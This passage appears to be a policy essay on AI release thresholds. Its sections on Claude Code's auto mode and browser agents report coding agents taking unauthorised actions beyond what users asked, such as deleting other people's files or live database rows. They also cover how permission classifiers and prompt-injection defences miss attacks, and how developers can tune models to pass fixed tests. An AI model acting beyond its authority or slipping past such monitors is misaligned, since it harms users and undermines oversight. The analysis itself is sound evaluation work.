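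OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out the standard while a particular model was waiting for release, when a company is most tempted to set a standard that the model can meet. However, Constantin's account suggests that OpenAI accepted delays and extra expense for the sake of caution. It paused about two weeks of training on models meant for release, put its largest planned run on hold, and began monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the resulting standard was demanding, because there was no earlier number to compare it with.

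The Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, repeats much of the Preparedness Framework's content. When OpenAI published the newer document in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document mentions preset scores but does not list them, and they apply to capability tests. A model that reaches one may have crossed into a more dangerous tier, so OpenAI then gathers further evidence and makes "a holistic judgment".

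OpenAI also commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. These conditions could partly serve as a threshold. For example, if the reasoning assumed that experts need days to find a universal jailbreak, and someone found one in an hour, OpenAI would have to reconsider the release. The commitment would be more useful to outsiders if OpenAI published the conditions for each model.

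OpenAI's most recent account of its process is *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the three stages of that process. A model starts in an isolated research environment, moves to use by OpenAI's staff, and then goes to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move.

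Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. Before a public release, OpenAI runs automated attacks against the model and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and the same board committee oversees the process. If the evidence does not meet the required standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

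日本時事新聞 states that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but gives no limit on how often an attack may succeed. The difference is understandable, because OpenAI controls its own shutdown mechanism but can't control what attackers will invent. The company could still commit to a maximum success rate under a stated test, as xAI once did, without promising anything about attacks nobody has thought of.

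OpenAI appears to be moving towards written arguments rather than numerical limits. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and feedback. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

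### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's comparison of twelve policies included version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both from 2025. Both versions relied on judgement but called for different kinds of evidence. Companies revise these policies often, so these versions may not reflect what the two companies require now.

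Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people who have basic technical training make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Before releasing such a model widely, Anthropic had to show through adversarial testing that attackers with realistic access and resources were very unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. It also had to show that it could detect misuse and fix new jailbreaks quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

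The requirement was about consistent help, so one successful jailbreak didn't have to block a release. Because it refers to attackers' resources, this is the closest of the company policies to an effort requirement. But Anthropic didn't specify a number of hours, a budget or a failure rate, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model that was jailbroken in seven hours had passed.

Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. When a model reached one, the company had to develop safeguards, test how well they withstood attacks, and write a safety case. One of the company's governance bodies had to find the safety case adequate before general release. As with Anthropic, no failure rate determined whether the model could be released.

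A safety case can make better use of test results than a fixed limit because it lets the developer explain, for example, that 3% of attacks worked but produced only harmless or useless information, or that only 0.1% worked but one was a universal jailbreak. The disadvantage is that the same developer chooses what to include and decides whether the argument is convincing.

### Risk acceptance in the EU code

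Much of the wording in the 2026 frameworks comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on this chapter, with separate headings for analysing a risk and for accepting it.

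The separation matters because a company could estimate a risk carefully and still have no rule for what to do about it. Under the code, the acceptance step works roughly as follows:

1. The company defines measurable tiers for each risk, mainly by what a model is able to do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.
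3. It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds each risk acceptable, and the overall risk as well. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, and repeat the assessment.

The safety margin should allow for the possibility that people will make the model more capable after the assessment by building better tools around it, that testers failed to draw out its full abilities, or that attackers will get around the safeguards.

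The code doesn't specify the margin, but a company could work one out for a failure rate. Suppose it is willing to accept a 4% failure rate in real use, and its earlier models failed about twice as often against real attackers as in tests. The new model's failure rate in the test would then have to be below 2%. With 200 independent trials, the company could be 95% confident of that only if the model never failed, because one failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.4%.

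OpenAI's example of a margin is about capability. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This allows for uncertainty by triggering stronger safeguards earlier, but it doesn't help decide how well those safeguards must work, which is where a failure rate would be relevant.

The code also lets a company do less testing if it can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already found acceptable. That saves effort on minor updates, but any mistake in the assessment of the older model carries over to the new one.

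The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable. The code requires it to define tiers, leave a margin and justify the decision, so a regulator can at least see the reasoning and challenge it. The company's public text may include little of this. xAI's June framework, for example, mentions risk tiers without defining them and a margin without giving its size.

### How specific the commitments are

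*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides the most detailed evidence on how specific these policies are. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and almost none of the companies had stated numerically how much risk they would tolerate.

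A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still score only 52%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but on nearly half of the weighted criteria, no company has a practice good enough to copy. Quantitative risk tolerance is one of the areas where the whole industry is weak.

The scores depend on a demanding comparison, because aviation engineers have decades of accident data and can test parts to destruction. AI developers have little data on real misuse and face attackers who adapt, so a low score for numerical precision may partly reflect honest uncertainty. The scores also measure what companies have written, so a company could score well with precise rules it ignores, or badly despite careful work it doesn't describe.

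Even so, the scoring undermines the defence that companies' vague policies are as specific as anyone could make them at this stage. The highest score was 35%, well below the 52% that current practice already allows. xAI has since removed the two release thresholds it had when the scoring came out in December 2025.

### Whether to fix numbers in advance

The main argument for setting a failure-rate limit in advance is that people who have spent a year building a model can easily find reasons to release it. Suppose a company has privately hoped for a failure rate below 5%, and the model scores 6%. Someone will point out that the test was unusually harsh, that a rival's model scored 9%, and that a fix will be ready within weeks. These points may all be true, which makes them persuasive. If the company has published a 5% limit, it can still release the model, but it has to admit breaking its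 own rule.

Judgement can also lead a developer to withhold a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). But when a company bases such a decision on judgement, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether the company will apply the same standard next time.

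One objection to fixed thresholds is that developers will tune their models to the test. Suppose a model answers 16 of 200 restricted queries, or 8%. The developer could block seven of those 16 individually. The measured rate would fall to 4.5%, below xAI's limit, but the model's behaviour on other dangerous questions would hardly change.

This can happen without any bad faith. xAI's filters looked for content related to a short list of critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. SecureBio helped identify those steps and build the benchmark. If the test queries closely followed the list, the filters would perform well on the test but might still miss dangerous questions about topics not on the list.

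A developer can also pass by testing repeatedly. A model with a true answer rate of 6% has about a 23% chance of meeting a 5% limit by luck, by answering fewer than 10 of 200 queries. If the developer tests five slightly different versions with the same true rate and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. The developer could then release that version and report its score accurately.

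Numbers also become outdated as models and attackers improve. In December 2025, xAI repeated its statement that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, and relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent cyberattacks. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out attacks. A hacking threshold based on the earlier view would have needed replacing by then. Attack tests can become outdated even faster, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they retested published defences.

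Koessler and colleagues' worry about unreliable risk estimates applies here too, since a precise limit can make a guess look like a finding. It can also encourage people to treat a failure rate of 4.9% as safe and 5.1% as dangerous, when the two are statistically indistinguishable.

These objections are strong when a company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and treats a pass as permission to release. They are weaker if passing is necessary for release but not sufficient. A model that passed would still have to undergo attacks by experts and a review of all the evidence, so the developer would gain less by tuning the model to the test.

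Companies could also make tuning harder. An outside organisation could hold the test queries and replace them regularly, and the company could report how many versions it had tested. The company could also require the upper bound on the failure rate, not just the measured rate, to be below the limit. When it changed the limit, it could report the new model's results under both the old and new rules, so that readers could see whether the model would have passed before the change. These measures would not help a company decide what the limit should be.

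A fixed limit on the failure rate makes the most sense for products such as browser agents, where a company can adjust the limit as it learns from failures. For help with weapons, expert judgement and requirements for how much effort an attack must take make more sense. Developers' written policies concentrate on weapons and other catastrophic risks, so most published criteria cover the dangers for which a failure rate is least useful. A browser agent that attackers can hijack 1% of the time usually has no published limit to meet.

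## Safer than what? The case of Claude Code's auto mode

When a product feature has no published failure limit, its developer can argue that it fails less often than whatever it replaces. Anthropic relied on this argument in August 2026, when it stopped requiring users on most plans to approve each action taken by its programming tool, Claude Code. In this setting, called auto mode, a classifier approves the actions instead. Anthropic published the evidence behind its decision, and several outsiders have tested the feature.

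### How auto mode works

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode it asks permission before most of these actions, which soon becomes tedious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the requests, and that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turned off the requests.

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts each action into one of three groups:

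1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do specific actions that the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the programmer can review them later.
3. A classifier, which is itself a language model, judges everything else, including most commands and web requests. Its quick first pass errs on the side of blocking. If that pass flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision.

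The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the content the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans that content. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

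### The 17% in the research preview

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March as a research preview that users had to switch on. Its announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), recommended using the mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage. Anthropic published three main results:

- The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted.
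- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.
- It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, in a sample of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions.

The first result is the closest to the risk that users face, but it comes from only 52 actions. The classifier missed nine of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30% for the miss rate. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

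The 17% miss rate was partly a choice. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second pass cut needless blocks about 20-fold and raised the miss rate about 2.6-fold.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

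Anthropic wrote that whether 17% was acceptable depended on what auto mode was compared with. It called the mode "a substantial improvement" for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully checked every action. Anthropic intended it for the first group, and for tasks where careful checking wasn't worth the trouble.

Anthropic could easily defend the claim that auto mode was better than no checks, because someone who skips every check misses every dangerous action. To make auto mode the default, Anthropic needed to show that it was also better than manual approval.

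### The case for making it the default

Auto mode became generally available in July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

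| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused. Even these testers would have lost little by relying on it, because using both checks would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers because their own projects weren't at risk, but this would have to explain a very large gap between them and the classifier. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier caught 89%. If programmers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands at five times the rate of a fresh tester, they would catch about 85%, still slightly fewer than the classifier.

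Anthropic also points out that users now approve 97% of permission requests. That is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are for safe actions, which a perfect reviewer would approve too. The testers' decline over a session is much better evidence that people stop reading.

The second piece of evidence comes from real use in May and June. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, recording how much harm each had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

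Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Auto mode was still an optional preview, and Anthropic had warned against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode sessions can also run for longer and so have more chances to go wrong, which could bias the comparison in the other direction.

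The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flagged a session in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose they flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 100,000, so auto mode would be more dangerous. Anthropic could have avoided both problems by assigning new users a mode at random and counting harm across all their sessions.

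The third piece of evidence comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code it was protecting. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

Those two rates combine attacks that Anthropic had seen with others that it hadn't. On the unseen attacks, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss nearly 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks of the same kinds.

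Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and none of the 720 succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate for such attacks is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts count as independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios do.

Zero successful attacks in 720 attempts is hardly any evidence that auto mode itself was responsible. With the permission checks off and no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. A model with that failure rate would get through 720 attempts without a failure about half the time.

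The attacks did succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode switched on. But Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test provides little information about attackers who study the current models and the classifier together.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans from the following week. It noted that the August data applied specifically to Claude Code. Anthropic had used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it gave no separate results for the other apps. The comparison could give a different result in those apps, because people who don't write code may be better or worse than programmers at judging permission requests, and the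 dangerous actions will often be different.

### Vague instructions

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

An independent test in April had already found a much higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling jobs, with deliberately vague instructions. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

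Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. Some of the misses also occurred because edits to project files skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions in the test, partly because Claude edited files directly when it couldn't find the tool it expected. Among the actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones.

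Auto mode performed worse than its miss rate suggests. It blocked 27 of 142 unauthorised actions (19.0%) and 22 of 111 authorised ones (19.8%), according to a summary of the paper, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* On these tasks, it was no better at telling the two kinds of action apart than a system that blocked a fifth of all actions at random.

The classifier seems to have blocked actions based on how dangerous they looked rather than whether the user had permitted them. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions in the tasks with the narrowest scope and 77.6% in those with the broadest. It also blocked authorised actions more often when the setting was riskier. This fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier usually detects danger but misjudges consent. Such tasks are also part of what the classifier is meant to handle, because Anthropic's March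 examples of what auto mode should block included guessing which job a user wanted to cancel.

For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in November on a newer version of Claude Code and on two similar products. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), compared with 93% for OpenAI's Codex and 80% for Qwen Code. The comparable figure from April is 70.3%, because Yang and colleagues counted only actions that the classifier checked. The confidence interval around the 54% is about 33% to 74%, so the classifier may or may not have improved.

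The classifier missed unauthorised actions mainly because it lacked information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from experiments but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent tried to delete somebody else's, and the classifier approved the action.

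Yang and colleagues then added a sentence with the missing rule and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorised actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting point was 67% rather than 54% because the classifier's decisions vary. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.) When the agents repeated all the tasks with these rules in the instructions, none of them attempted an unauthorised action.

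Using Claude Opus 5.5 as a stronger classifier helped less. Misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to give a verdict whenever an action reached the second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

These results partly excuse the classifier, because it can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given. They also reveal an advantage of human review, which is that users know which files are theirs and what they meant by a vague request. Anthropic's experiment could not have measured this advantage, because the paid testers had no projects of their own in the study and the danger was obvious from the command itself. A programmer who actually reads a request to delete a colleague's files can refuse it, while the classifier may lack the information needed to block it.

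Nobody knows how often real users would catch such actions. If they caught 13.6%, as the testers did, auto mode would have been slightly better even in April, when it caught 19%. If they caught half, auto mode would have been much worse in April and about equal in November.

### An attack that usually worked

Two weeks after the default changed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that ran an attacker's program on the user's computer. He tried three variants five times each, and they worked in 60% to 80% of runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger considered the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

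With so few runs, the rates are very imprecise. Four successes in five attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Even 28% is far above the 4% bound from Trajectory Labs' test.

The two results cover different attacks, so they don't conflict. Trajectory Labs tested hidden instructions. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated Rehberger's attack as a prompt injection, then corrected this to say that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the attacker. Anthropic's prompt injection result therefore stands, but a user whose computer is running an attacker's program has been hacked whether or not prompt injection was the cause.

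In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A needless block usually wastes a little time, but in these runs it protected the attacker.

Rehberger's result is weaker evidence against the claim that auto mode is safer than manual approval. He didn't test whether people would have refused the same actions, and many users would probably have approved them all, since each step looked harmless on its own. The attack does refute the stronger claim, made on stage by Anthropic's Cat Wu shortly before the default changed and reported by Willison, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

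### Choosing the baseline

In March, Anthropic compared auto mode with careful review and conceded that auto mode was arguably worse. By August, it was comparing auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts". Both comparisons can be correct, and an average is a reasonable basis for a default, which applies to everyone who doesn't choose for themselves. But careful users get the same default, and the experiment can't show how many careful users there are. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that one tester in seven is always careful or that every tester is careful one time in seven.

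Auto mode is easiest to justify for people who were already skipping permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. Unless those users were working in an isolated environment, almost any classifier would make them safer, even one that missed 81% of unauthorised actions.

Manual mode is also Anthropic's own design, and the worse that design is, the easier it is for auto mode to beat. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to carry out single actions. This gap suggests that people pay attention when questions are infrequent and worth answering, though they may just disagree with plans more often. A fairer baseline might be a manual mode that asks only about a few consequential actions, such as deleting something Claude didn't create. Anthropic's experiment compared the classifier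 only with the existing manual mode, whose constant requests had worn users out.

Another alternative is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Rehberger and Willison recommend one because it limits the damage even if a classifier misses the danger. Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but considers them hard to maintain, since users have to configure each new capability and network access breaks the isolation. Users can also combine a sandbox with auto mode, so auto mode's safety advantage over manual approval is not a reason to skip the sandbox.

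A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because people may let an agent do more when they no longer have to approve each step. The testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. At those rates, the number of dangerous actions would have to rise almost eightfold before more of them got through in auto mode. That seems unlikely, since Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the mode produce about 25% more code changes. The margin could be tiny when instructions are vague. If people also missed 86.4% of unauthorised actions in that situation, and auto mode missed 81%, a 7% increase in such actions would cancel the benefit.

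### One flaw shared by every user

Different people make different mistakes. If an attacker got the same dangerous command in front of 1,000 people like the testers, about 136 would refuse it, and some of them might report it. If the attacker instead found a command that always got past the classifier, it would work on all 1,000 users, and probably none of them would notice in time to warn the others.

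The number of victims would be fairly similar, at 864 and 1,000, because the testers were such poor reviewers. Losing the 136 people who might raise the alarm could matter more, since the attack would then continue for longer. A shared classifier is also a more attractive target, because an attacker can install Claude Code, practise against the classifier that protects everyone else, and attack real users only once the method works reliably.

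On the other hand, Anthropic can improve the classifier for everyone at once, as it did after Apollo's tests, but it can't update people to stop them from tiring after 50 requests. Whether a shared flaw does more harm than scattered human error therefore depends largely on how quickly Anthropic notices an attack and responds, which the August evidence doesn't measure.

### Security or convenience

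When Rehberger reported his attack, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. It now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, although organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

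Anthropic used safety results to justify the new default, then described auto mode as a convenience when someone broke it. These positions are consistent, because auto mode can be safer than manual approval without guaranteeing anything. But they give Anthropic different responsibilities. An attack that usually gets past a security measure is a defect that Anthropic should fix, whereas the same attack on a convenience is a known limitation that users have to protect themselves against.

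The description of auto mode matters more when it is a default than when it is an option. In March, people who used auto mode had switched it on themselves, and the announcement recommended using it in isolated environments. Since August, many users have had it without choosing it, though they see a notice with a link to the documentation the first time. The August announcement still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, but it didn't repeat the advice about isolated environments.

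Anthropic could resolve most of this tension by listing the attacks it expects auto mode to stop and, for each, the miss rate at which it would restore manual approval. Rehberger's attack would then be either a failure to meet a stated standard or a risk that users knew they were taking.

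## Limited, delayed and refused releases

Developers often respond to a mediocre test result by restricting a behaviour's release, then loosening the restrictions as results improve. Anthropic, for example, offered auto mode as an optional preview for several months before making it the default in Claude Code.

In the expected-harm formula, the total depends on how often a feature could meet an attack, what share of those occasions are attacks, how many attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. Different restrictions reduce different factors:

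| Restriction | What it mainly reduces | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer users | Exposures | Each remaining user faces the same risk as before |
| Fewer permissions | Harm per success | The agent becomes less useful |
| Confirmation of risky steps | Share of attacks that succeed | Users approve without reading |
| Blocked types of website | Harm per success, and sometimes exposures | The list of sites is incomplete |
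| Warning labels | Exposures | Users ignore them |
| Vetted access | Share of requests that are attacks | An attacker passes the vetting or steals an account |

Most of these restrictions don't make the model harder to fool. If a company stops its email agent from writing to new addresses, hostile emails will mislead the model as often as before, but a hijacked agent can no longer forward tax documents to a stranger.

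Because the factors multiply, several modest restrictions can have a large combined effect. A company that halves the exposures, the success rate and the harm per success cuts the expected harm to an eighth. The real reduction may be smaller if the restrictions protect the same people. For example, users who heed a warning label probably also read confirmation requests.

Confirmations may help less than they seem to. In Anthropic's auto mode experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users of a browser agent were equally inattentive, confirmations would only reduce a 10% attack success rate to about 8.6%. Users may be more attentive if the agent asks only before a purchase or another serious step.

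### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic has changed the terms of its browser extension several times and published failure rates as it did so. The extension, first called Claude for Chrome and now Claude in Chrome, lets the model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the accounts a user is logged in to. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) announced a trial in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan.

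Before the trial, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, the model deleted the user's messages without confirmation, following instructions in an email. The new safeguards stopped that attack. They also reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, though Anthropic didn't report the number of attempts.

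Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which the extension acts mostly without asking. By default, the extension asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. Most participants therefore had a protection that was missing from the tests that produced the 11.2% figure.

The trial had other limits too:

- Users chose which websites the extension could access.
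- Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content.
- It asked for participants whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.
- It advised them to begin with sites they trusted and to avoid legal and medical ones.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining that releasing such an agent was a good idea without completely reliable protection. His criticism is much stronger for a general release than for a trial with 1,000 people. Suppose each participant ran ten sessions a day and one session in 100,000 met an attack, as in the earlier invented example. The group would meet one attack every ten days, and at an 11.2% success rate, one attack would succeed about every three months. With a million users, about 11 attacks would succeed every day.

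The same arithmetic limits what a company can learn about real attacks from a trial. On these figures, the participants would encounter about nine attacks in three months, too few to measure the success rate with any precision, so Anthropic would still need artificial attacks. But it could learn a good deal about how people use a browser agent, and it said that internal tests couldn't reproduce the full complexity of real browsing.

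Anthropic wanted to get its failure rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it didn't publish a numerical target. On 24 November 2025, it opened the extension to all Max subscribers as a beta. It said that better resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision, and reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards.

The 11.2% and the 1.4% come from different tests. In the test that produced the 1.4%, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had up to 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks the model encountered, 1.4% succeeded, or roughly 30 to 45 attacks. These could all have come in one environment or been spread across many.

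Fortunately, Anthropic also ran the original safeguards through the newer test:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The rate fell nearly eightfold from Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones. The cruder comparison of 11.2% with 1.4% gives about the same answer by coincidence. Most of the improvement came from the safeguards, since replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 under the original safeguards would have reduced the rate only to 7.6%.

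Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk", but it expanded access anyway. The risk to each user had fallen, but the total number of successful attacks could easily have risen, because many more people could now use the extension. In the invented example, a million users at a 1.4% success rate would suffer more than a hundred times as many successful attacks as 1,000 users at 11.2%. Expanding access isn't necessarily a mistake, since the benefits also grow with the number of users. But justifying a wider release by a lower failure rate addresses only the risk to each user, not total harm.

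On 18 December, Anthropic expanded access to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans. It gave no new failure rate with that update, but administrators could restrict the extension to approved sites or switch it off for their whole organisation.

By 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, none of the attacks in the original test succeeded against the company's newest models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore retired the test and used stronger attacks from professionals. On the new test, the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 cut Opus 4.5's failure rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%, though they had cut it from 8.0% to 1.4% on the old one.

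If Anthropic had used the harder test in November 2025, it would have been deciding whether to expand a product that attacks succeeded against one time in six. The expansion may still have been right, because criminals at the time may have been less skilled than the professionals. But the 1.4% figure measured the extension's resistance only to techniques Anthropic already knew about, and its users would also face others.

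With the current safeguards, no attack in the harder test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.3% of the time, and Anthropic checked by hand that the successful ones were all in low-severity scenarios.

Anthropic has used part of this improvement to make the extension more convenient. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the version that runs through Claude Cowork now approves actions automatically by default, using the same mechanism as auto mode, and pauses when something looks risky. The extension now asks permission before visiting financial sites, which Anthropic blocked entirely in the trial. Both changes give a hijacked agent more chances to do damage, so they make sense only if the attack success rate has really fallen.

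The extension is now available on every paid plan, although the same help page still describes it as a beta in Chrome itself. Anthropic continues to block adult and pirated content and requires confirmation for some actions, such as downloading a file. It strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents or medical information, and makes users responsible for everything the model does in their browser.

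The help page also gives an attack success rate of under 0.08% for Opus 4.8, measured with an attacker that combines known techniques. This seems to be the test that Anthropic retired for being too easy, so the figure probably understates what a skilled attacker could do. The page does warn that the risk "is not zero" and that new attacks may emerge.

### OpenAI's browsing agents

OpenAI also began with a research preview when it released Operator, a browsing agent. OpenAI's July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a successor that kept Operator's controls. OpenAI added safeguards because the new agent would reach more users and could run commands as well as browse.

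OpenAI relied heavily on fixing problems after launch for the agent in its Atlas browser. In December 2025, it reported that it had sent all Atlas users a retrained agent after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. Finding an attack before criminals do can prevent the harm, and a quick fix limits the harm if they find it first. But OpenAI's account of the update didn't include the attacks' success rate before or after the fix, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the update made the agent.

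Two months later, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who can't accept the remaining risk. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as optional and intended for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI first offered it to large organisations, schools and healthcare providers, and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

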